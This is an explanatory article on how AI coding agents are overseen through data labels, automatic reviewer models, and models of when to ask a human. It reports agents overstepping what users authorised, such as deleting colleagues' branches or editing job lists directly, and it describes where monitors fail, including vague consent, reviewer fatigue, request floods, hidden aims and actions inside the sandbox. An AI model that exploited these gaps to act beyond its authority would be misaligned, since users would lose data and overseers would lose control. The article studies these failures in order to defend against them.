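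Label creep could be especially troublesome for coding agents, because an agent that reads a public web page early in a task could then need approval for almost every consequential command. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes newer systems that trace influence in finer detail. One of them, Agent-Sentry, tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive inputs to a tool, which could avoid some needless approval requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents.

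### The first products

Wang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that products did not use data labels, but on 20 May Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental setting in the coding agent Copilot CLI, though the setting so far covers only selected tools. Both features are optional, so few users are likely to have encountered them.

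According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Agent Framework can turn a failed check into an approval request that names the tool and the label responsible. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public by default, so the missing label can go unnoticed. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should make this default stricter.

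GitHub uses labels to decide what an agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that removes comments and other content below a chosen level of trust before the agent sees them. The level depends on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer (someone who runs the project) has endorsed the content. A project can let maintainers endorse a comment with a thumbs-up, which takes almost no effort. But a maintainer who only means to agree with a comment could unintentionally let the agent read it. The filter does not yet prevent an agent from leaking private data.

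Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to the effort of labelling and a mismatch with how users think. These products avoid much of that problem by inferring labels from things people already understand, such as who wrote a comment. But users can still see technical language. In Microsoft's sample rule for a chat channel, the request includes a warning that sending a message "would declassify it to users with IDs", followed by a list of codes.

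### Harm that the labels allow

An action can pass the check and still be a mistake. In the branch case, the instruction came from the user and the branch names came from the team's own server. If the project is private, GitHub's labels would mark its contents as trusted, so the check would let the agent delete the branches without asking the user. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels cannot prevent harm from a model that invents facts or misreads its task. Labels defend well against prompt injection and catch some accidental leaks, but they offer little protection against overreach.

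Hiding untrusted text can make an agent's judgement worse. In one test of FIDES, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without opening the payment's description, which FIDES had hidden. FIDES allowed the change because the agent had read nothing untrusted. An email containing injected instructions can also make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, which Costa and colleagues' usual rules would allow the agent to send.

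Nikolaou and colleagues add rules about the whole plan, which can require a person's approval whatever the labels show. In their example, an agent may not cut a computer off from the network without approval from the security incident team. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool, and returns any path that lacks the approval step to the planner for repair. The same method could require the user's agreement before the agent deletes branches on the server. Somebody would have to think of that rule in advance. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops when it checks a plan.

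## Automatic reviewers that allow, block or ask

An automatic reviewer is usually a second language model that reads a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It is meant to resolve doubts that data labels cannot, such as what a user meant by "old branches".

In April 2026 Wang and colleagues found no product that compared an agent's actions with the user's request. Claude Code now does this by default, in auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is Claude Code's starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

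### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose an agent proposes a command that deletes every old branch on the shared server. As Anthropic explains, an action can pass through up to four checks:

1. Stored rules. Tools that only read or search run at once, and so does any action that matches a narrow allow rule. No such rule covers this deletion.
2. Edits inside the project. The agent may create and change files in the project folder without review, because a programmer can inspect and reverse the changes through version control. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes on to the reviewer.
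3. A fast filter. A model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the command runs.
4. A slower check. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversibly destroying data or changing shared resources that the agent did not create. There are narrow exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. The reviewer considers the rules, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches therefore does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a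 question rather than an instruction.

### What the reviewer sees, and what follows a block

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a branch definitely belongs to the user. It leaves out the results because hostile text usually reaches an agent through them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent when they seem to contain a prompt injection.

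Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. A reviewer that could read the explanations and results did worse on cases of overreach. One that could read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

The reviewer therefore has less information than the agent. It receives the branch names in a deletion command, but not the list that shows who created each branch. By August, Anthropic had added some facts to its input, including whether a repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved changes.

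A block does not normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if it is unattended. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May have included a block.

### Error rates in March 2026

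When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published results for the fast filter alone and for the whole process. The tests included harmless actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and real cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
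|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the filter blocked and can overturn those blocks, so adding it can raise the miss rate but not lower it. On these figures, it overturns about 95 per cent of the filter's false alarms and about 11 per cent of its correct blocks.

That trade-off looks better once we account for how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Among a million actions, the filter alone would block about 930 dangerous ones and 85,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of blocks would be mistakes. With the slower check, there would be about 830 correct blocks and 4,000 false alarms, so about one block in six would be correct. Because most blocks would still be mistakes, there is good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent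 before asking the user. The agent can often finish the work another way, and a user who received five false alarms for every real one might soon stop reading them.

The 17 per cent miss rate is a rough estimate, because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The rate may be higher in ordinary use, because the sample includes only cases that somebody noticed. Overreach that looks so reasonable that nobody objects may also be harder for a model to spot.

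In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the reviewer treats this as permission for the agent to overwrite the history on the server. In other cases, it relied too heavily on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

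These misses partly support Wang and colleagues' argument about missing information. A second model cannot determine from "clean up the PR" whether the user would accept a rewritten history, but it can detect that the request doesn't settle this, which would be enough for it to block the action or ask. Anthropic does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure, and it repeated this caution when it made the mode the default.

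### A test with 128 ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests that leave room for overreach. They wrote 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. Fixed rules determined which targets each request authorised.

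The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81 per cent of the unauthorised ones.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Branch deletion only | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |

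Part of the gap between 81 and 17 per cent comes from file edits. In 93 cases the agent edited a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and the agent edited the lists directly when it could not find the usual command. In many real projects, editing such a list would not delete anything. But some teams keep files that control live systems in the project folder, so unreviewed edits are a real risk for them.

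Even among the actions that the reviewer did judge, it missed 70 per cent. Ji and colleagues had deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, such as similarly named branches with different owners. A reviewer needs ownership information to tell these apart, but auto mode withholds the tool results that would show it. The reviewer also seemed to judge partly by the size of an action, as it more readily blocked a command that deleted many branches than one that deleted only a colleague's branch.

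Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's. Their test concentrates on difficult borderline cases, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and were ones that someone had already noticed. Neither figure estimates the share of all overreach that auto mode misses. The test also used simulated tools, a single agent model and one run of each prompt. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

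The results nevertheless weaken Anthropic's assurance about the branch case. The company says auto mode would block a mass deletion that follows from a vague request, and the test suggests that mass deletions are easier to catch. But a user who asks the agent to delete old branches could still lose a colleague's branch to a narrower command. Overall, auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 per cent with no permission checks to 32.8 per cent.

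### Results from August 2026

In the flagged Claude Code sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4 per cent) than with manual approval (6.3 per cent). Anthropic says the gap persisted at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data.

The choice of sessions could produce such a gap even if auto mode prevented nothing. If long, unattended sessions attract more flags for harmless reasons, the flagged auto mode sessions would include more harmless ones, and the share with serious harm would fall. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so results may differ for people who have used auto mode since August because it was already switched on.

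Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, avoided this problem by testing the reviewer on the same attacks before and after Anthropic improved it. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had shown Anthropic some of these attacks, so the better evidence comes from a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The attacks were invented and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7 per cent miss rate does not apply to ordinary overreach.

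### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in late April 2026. When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, a reviewing agent can decide in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

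The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, which suggests few false alarms. But people's approvals are a weak standard for judging a reviewer, because the staff may have been wrong to approve some of the requests it denied.

The table compares the two products, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the current details of Codex.

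| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it judges | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project, unless a rule allows them | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, visit a new website or use certain connected tools |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
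| When it halts the agent | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| How the user can overrule it | Tell the agent to go ahead, or leave auto mode | Approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

The Codex reviewer could read a list of branch owners and detect that a deletion affects colleagues. It can also look up missing facts, although OpenAI says it rarely does. But hostile text in a tool result may reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Neither company has published a test of the same reviewer with each kind of information on the same ambiguous requests and attacks, so it is unclear which choice prevents more harm.

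Auto-review does not review actions inside the sandbox, much as auto mode does not review edits inside the project. Both products therefore depend on someone having kept valuable data out of the area where the agent can act freely. Codex still asks the user directly before it takes control of an application on the user's computer.

### Deciding when to ask

A reviewer that can only allow or block has no good option for the branch request. The user may want the deletion, and a single question would settle it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user, or refuse. The model asks when the action is acceptable in itself but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and it writes the question. It refuses when no intention would justify the action.

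The model gives each answer a probability, written *p<sub>E</sub>*, *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>R</sub>*. If refusing is the most probable, the action does not run. Otherwise the program compares the other two:

$$q=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

The program runs an action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold set by the operator. If *q* is lower, the program asks the user. No threshold can allow an action that has been refused. Suppose that, for a deletion, the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, so that *q* is about 0.67. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.78 gave the best balance of errors in a password manager and 0.38 in a system for support tickets. With these thresholds, the program would ask about the deletion in the password manager and run it in the ticketing system.

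Chen and colleagues collected actions from agents working on nine real programs filled with invented data, and added cases from existing tests. SAFETY SENTRY gave the expected answer in 91.0 per cent of the test cases, compared with 72.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model tested. SAFETY SENTRY asked needlessly in 5.1 per cent of the cases where it should have executed the action, and it executed 5.0 per cent of the actions it should have asked about.

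Training explains a good deal of that 18-point lead. SAFETY SENTRY was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the other models had only a written description of the task. Where to draw the line between asking and executing is partly a convention, so training on labelled examples gives a model an advantage. On an email system that was absent from the training data, the lead shrank to 4.5 points (85.4 per cent against 80.8). SAFETY SENTRY also asked more often there when it should have gone ahead, doing so in 16.5 per cent of those cases.

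SAFETY SENTRY was better at adapting to different users. Chen and colleagues wrote short profiles of cautious users, permissive users and attackers trying to remove a safety limit. They then chose cases in which the profile changed the right answer. SAFETY SENTRY scored 88.4 per cent without the profiles and 87.0 per cent with them, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5 per cent to 56.5 per cent. The profiles stated the relevant preferences explicitly, which real users seldom do.

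A program can also try to infer a person's preferences from their past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what information an imaginary assistant should share with various tools, for example whether it should give a travel service their passport number. They then combined a language model that read a person's earlier answers with a method that looked for people who had answered similarly.

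The combined system predicted 85.1 per cent of the choices correctly. Without any history from the person, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and the person's answers to one to four requests raised it by 10.8 per cent. Among its most confident predictions, 94.4 per cent were correct, so a product could decide those requests automatically and ask the person about the others.

A prediction counted as "right" if it matched what the person chose. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants often shared more or less than was appropriate, so a program that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those errors. The choices were also hypothetical and concerned personal data. Someone's willingness to share a birth date with an airline is unlikely to predict whether they want an agent to delete a branch.

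### Learning from careless approvals

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults the developer. After every decision, the agent updates a statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, including their size, how security-sensitive they are and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. Actions with high scores run silently. Those with middling scores also run, but the agent leaves a line for the developer to read later. It asks the developer first only when the score is low. For example, the agent can become less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about another file after three refusals.

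In a small test with 11 file changes, Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig a made-up history of decisions by a cautious developer. A judging model judged that four of the changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. When the developer was permissive, Hedwig asked four times unnecessarily and Claude Code never asked. The test is too small to rank the products, but it shows that a history of decisions can change an agent's behaviour.

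Nobody had to read anything to produce that history, and a real one may reflect habit more than judgement. Hedwig takes an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a sign that a developer wants fewer requests. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests, so Hedwig would probably classify most of them this way. But careful and careless users can have almost the same approval rate, so a system that learned from that rate would treat them alike.

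The mistake can then persist, because a developer who approves requests without reading them receives fewer requests, has fewer chances to refuse, and so gives the system little evidence of the mistake. The approvals are also mostly for harmless actions. Approving twenty uploads to a branch is no evidence that a developer would agree to delete the branch, but a model that judges similarity too loosely may treat it as evidence. Anthropic's reviewer made much the same error when it accepted an earlier approval as consent for a new action.

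Hedwig has some protection against this. It also records how carefully developers review changes, what they correct and whether later tests fail. Developers can withdraw individual preferences and set hard limits that the learned model cannot override. Designers could go further by giving more weight to refusals and corrections, which take more effort than clicking "approve", and by never letting approvals alone stop the system from asking about an irreversible action. Shukla and colleagues' test used decisions that matched a consistent set of preferences, so it does not show how Hedwig behaves with a developer who approves without reading.

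### Can one model guard another?

Wang and colleagues object that a model guarding an agent shares the agent's weaknesses. Text that deceives the agent might also deceive the reviewer, and a reviewer trained similarly might misread a vague request the same way. If both interpret "old branches" to include those on the server, the reviewer won't catch the agent's mistake.

One reply is to give the reviewer different information and a different job from the agent's. Auto mode's reviewer never reads the web page that misled the agent, so instructions on the page cannot reach it directly. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the reviewer also has a narrower job, because it only has to decide whether one action should run. This separation helps most with prompt injection. It helps less with overreach, because the agent and the reviewer still rely on the same ambiguous words from the user.

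Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times against each model in a test that Anthropic commissioned. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

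| | With automatic review | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But those models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test shows very little about what the reviewer added. The Codex figures are more informative, since attacks succeeded about 70 per cent less often with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction, because turning the checks off in Codex also removes the sandbox.

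The test has clear limits as a comparison of the products. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

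Using a reviewer from another company may avoid shared weaknesses, but it can also make results worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, though it studied the review of code and not of permissions. When GPT-5.5 wrote the code, 71.6 per cent of its solutions passed. Its own review raised that to 84.5 per cent, and a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised it to 89.7. When Claude wrote the code, its own review left the rate at 91.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8. A different reviewer therefore helped only when it was also the stronger programmer. GPT-5.5's improvement after reviewing its own code also shows that a model does not necessarily repeat its mistakes when it looks again.

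A more promising response is to show the reviewer what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files. Instructions stored in the project determine what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. No reviewer, whichever company trained it, can tell these cases apart by reading only the command.

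CAPER takes a snapshot of a sandbox, then runs the agent's command in the sandbox with the network switched off. It then gives a model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it tried to make. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

On 682 development tasks that carried a risk of harm, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool concealed the harm, 7.8 per cent ended in harm with CAPER and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the other systems. CAPER blocked only 1 per cent of matching tasks whose tools were harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's reviewer, so its results do not measure the product that people use.

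CAPER can undo only what happens inside its sandbox. If an agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, the report would show an attempted connection and no deleted branches. The reviewer would again have to judge the deletion from the command and the user's request.

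## Models of a reviewer's limited attention

If an automatic reviewer cannot tell whether a user wants branches deleted from the server, it can ask the user. But each request takes some of the user's time, may delay other requests and may leave the user less careful with the next one. Researchers have built mathematical models of these effects to work out when an agent should ask. Most of their numbers are assumptions, so the models are more useful for understanding what makes a question worthwhile than for setting an exact threshold for when a product should ask.

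### When one action is worth a question

Suppose a program can either run an agent's action or ask a person first. Let *p* be the probability that the action is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, *r* the person's catch rate and *c* the cost of the person's attention. Asking is worthwhile if the expected harm that the person would prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

$$p\,r\,H>c$$

Suppose that one action in 2,000 is dangerous and would do €10,000 of damage, and that each answer takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time, worth 50 cents. A perfect reviewer would prevent an average of €5 of damage per request. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, so asking them would prevent an average of 85 cents of damage, more than the answer costs. After 50 or more requests they caught about 5 per cent, so asking them would prevent only 25 cents,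 less than the answer costs.

Often the program can also block the action outright. Let *B* be the value of the work lost when it blocks a harmless action. Leaving aside harmless actions that the person refuses, the expected costs of the three choices are

$$\text{run: }pH\qquad\text{ask: }c+p(1-r)H\qquad\text{block: }(1-p)B$$

If *B* is €20, the cheapest choice depends heavily on the catch rate:

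| Catch rate | Run the action if the chance of danger is below | Block it if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 52 |
| 17% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 430 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 490 |

Asking the reviewer is best for actions whose risk falls between the two limits. That range is wide for a careful reviewer and nearly disappears for a tired one. The figures here are invented, but a lower catch rate always narrows the range from both ends. The riskiest actions are therefore the wrong ones to leave to an inattentive reviewer, who will approve most of them.

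This calculation treats the user only as a detector of danger. A user who is bad at spotting dangerous commands may still correctly answer a question about their own intent.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study the general form of this choice as *learning to defer*, in which a program learns both to make decisions and to recognise which ones to hand to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to Chow's work in 1957 on programs that could decline to classify an input. Such a program considers only its own confidence, so it may hand over a case that the person finds even harder. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed taking the person's accuracy into account as well. If every mistake is equally bad and asking costs nothing, the best rule is to hand over a case *x* when

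$$\Pr(\text{person is right}\mid x)\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{program is right}\mid x)$$

Approval requests show why those two conditions matter. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and a user refuses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and 3 per cent of harmless ones. The user would be right 96.9 per cent of the time. A program that allowed everything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so under this rule it would never ask the user, however much damage the one dangerous action did.

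*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) removes both conditions with a system called DeCCaF. The system learns from past decisions how likely each team member is to be right about each kind of case, giving more weight to more serious mistakes. It then assigns each batch of cases together, keeping everyone within their workload limits. Without these limits, always picking the most accurate person could send every case to one team member.

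Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main setting, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 18 times as much as rejecting a genuine one. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 per cent across the settings. A company with several people answering agents' requests could assign work in a similar way, but a programmer working alone could not. The simulated analysts also did not become less accurate over the day, as real reviewers probably do.

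### Reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue to a model of agents' approval requests. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After *l* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(l)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\,l-C)\bigr)$$

If *C* is 25, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review after the 25th. At the 45th it is 0.6, so 40 per cent of dangerous actions pass. It falls to 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

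Turan simulated this reviewer with 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult. Turan alone had labelled them, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, although people often disagree about what is risky. Fixed rules and Anthropic's Claude Haiku model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to the reviewer. Ignoring fatigue, and counting a missed action of the worst kind as 50 times as costly as a needless request, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything. With fatigue, the safest policy was to ask less:

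| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps in this model only because the program uses risk scores to hold back many harmless ones, which leaves the reviewer less tired when dangerous ones arrive. If the program chose actions at random, more reviews would always catch more dangerous actions, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches a fifth of them. The best share of actions to escalate also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were unsafe to run without approval, whereas nearly all of an agent's ordinary actions are harmless, so the best share in practice is probably much lower than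 64 per cent.

Turan says that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Even the most exhausted reviewer in the model catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of a session.

Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 models a weaker reviewer. The safest share of actions to escalate stays the same, because the chance of catching each escalated action falls by the same factor. But with *C* at 25, about 90 per cent of dangerous actions pass at that share, compared with 93 per cent if the program escalates everything. Choosing the right number of requests therefore lowers the share that pass by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 15 on the original curve. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, clearer requests and automatic blocks would probably help far more than a better threshold.

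A flood of requests has the same effect as fatigue, whether it comes from a badly configured agent or from an attacker hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Asking less often about routine actions leaves the reviewer with more attention to spare, but in Turan's simulation a large enough flood eventually used that up too.

### Evidence for a fatigue curve

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, a system for classifying images that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. Only cases sent to the expert cause fatigue, so FALCON learns to save a fresh expert for cases that are hard for it. It also keeps the expert's total workload between a preset minimum and maximum.

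FALCON's advantage was larger when the expert tired quickly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four existing methods on images from 100 categories, scoring each method's accuracy across different divisions of work between program and expert. When the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern they would face, FALCON beat the best of the other four by 5 points out of 100 if the expert tired quickly, and by 0.8 points if the expert hardly tired.

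Zhang and colleagues take their comparison with real people from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which correct recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. That is a relative drop of about 15 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent among Anthropic's testers. The steeper decline among the testers is not surprising, because radiologists read mammograms as their main work, whereas an approval request interrupts something else. A curve from medicine may therefore be a poor guide to people who supervise agents.

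Fatigue can also make reviewers raise more false alarms, an error that Turan's model leaves out. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A tired supervisor of agents might likewise start refusing requests just to avoid thinking about them.

Mou and colleagues trained a program on how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and updated it with the expert's recent results, instead of assuming a particular curve. They tested it partly on real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 images and whose accuracy had changed as they worked. Compared with a program that assumed constant accuracy, it raised the combined accuracy of person and program by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

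Nearly all of the gain came from knowing when accuracy usually fell. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding their recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for approval requests, because a program seldom gets feedback on whether an approval was correct. But Mou and colleagues already had each person's accuracy curve to train on, and a company would first have to measure one for its own reviewers. The researchers also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

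### Requests that wait too long

Even a reviewer who never tires can answer only so many requests in an hour. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, treats requests as a queue. Suppose that they arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and that one reviewer can answer an average of μ an hour, some quickly and some slowly. Under the usual assumptions about this randomness, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

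$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}$$

If a reviewer can answer 30 requests an hour and receives 20, each request waits 4 minutes on average. At 28 requests an hour the average wait is 28 minutes, and at 29 it is 58. At 30 the queue grows without limit, because the reviewer cannot make up for time lost when no requests were waiting. A second reviewer would cut the 28-minute wait to about half a minute.

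Under Besanson's rule, an escalation is useless if the answer comes too late to undo the action. The company must then add reviewers, block that kind of action, or have the program refuse any request that nobody answers in time. Letting unanswered requests through would remove oversight when reviewers were busiest. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, but *SARC* itself acknowledges that a rule that triggers more often makes the queue longer.

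The rule is easiest to apply when a person reviews an action after it has run. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, which is enough time to get through almost any review queue, but an email to a customer leaves no time for review. If the agent pauses before acting, there is nothing to undo yet, so the limit is a deadline for the reviewer's answer. In Besanson's main example, a purchasing agent pauses any order of €50,000 or more, and the program refuses the order if no manager responds within 600 seconds.

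Many requests can miss the 600-second deadline even when the average wait is well within it. With 20 requests an hour, the average wait is 4 minutes, but about one request in eight would wait more than ten minutes before the reviewer looked at it. With 28 an hour, about two in three would. The true shares would be lower, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for the others, but a company should still check how many requests miss the deadline as well as the average wait.

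Agents can also shorten the queue by planning around the rules, so that fewer of their actions need approval. Besanson argues that when the queue is nearly full, halving the number of requests helps more than adding reviewers. For waiting time alone, the formula gives the opposite result. Halving 28 requests an hour leaves a wait of 1 minute 45 seconds, about three times as long as with a second reviewer. But fewer requests also take less attention in total, should slow fatigue, and don't require the company to pay another reviewer.

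### Asking less as the backlog grows

Besanson's triggers for escalation stay the same however long the queue becomes. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, instead adjust the threshold from moment to moment. In their model, an automated system either decides a case itself or sends it to a team of people. The system's reliability can change without warning, for example when the cases it receives start to differ from those it was trained on. Let *s* be the case's risk score, *θ* the current state of the system and *n* the number of cases already with the team. The system should escalate when

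$$D(s,\theta)\;\ge\;c+\bigl[V(n+1,\theta)-V(n,\theta)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the expected damage if the system decides the case itself, *c* is the direct cost of a review, and *V* is the company's total expected cost from then on. The difference in brackets is the price of congestion, the future cost of adding one more case to the queue. The earlier formula, *prH* > *c*, has the same structure, but Wang and Rachev assume that people are always right and add a cost of attention that changes with the queue.

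In the simulation, the expected damage from a case with risk score *s* is 50*s*² when the system works normally and 100*s*² when it has become less reliable, and a review costs 2. If the price of congestion were zero, the system would ask the reviewer about any case with a risk score of at least 0.2. If a backlog raised the price to 6, the threshold would rise to 0.4. If the system then became less reliable while the price stayed at 6, the threshold would fall to about 0.28.

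Wang and Rachev prove that a longer queue never lowers the threshold, and that lower reliability never raises it if the added risk outweighs any increase in the penalty for congestion. They also find that if the cases people must review for safety arrive faster than the team can handle them, either the backlog grows for ever or the system decides some of those cases itself. No threshold can prevent this, so the company needs more reviewers or less work.

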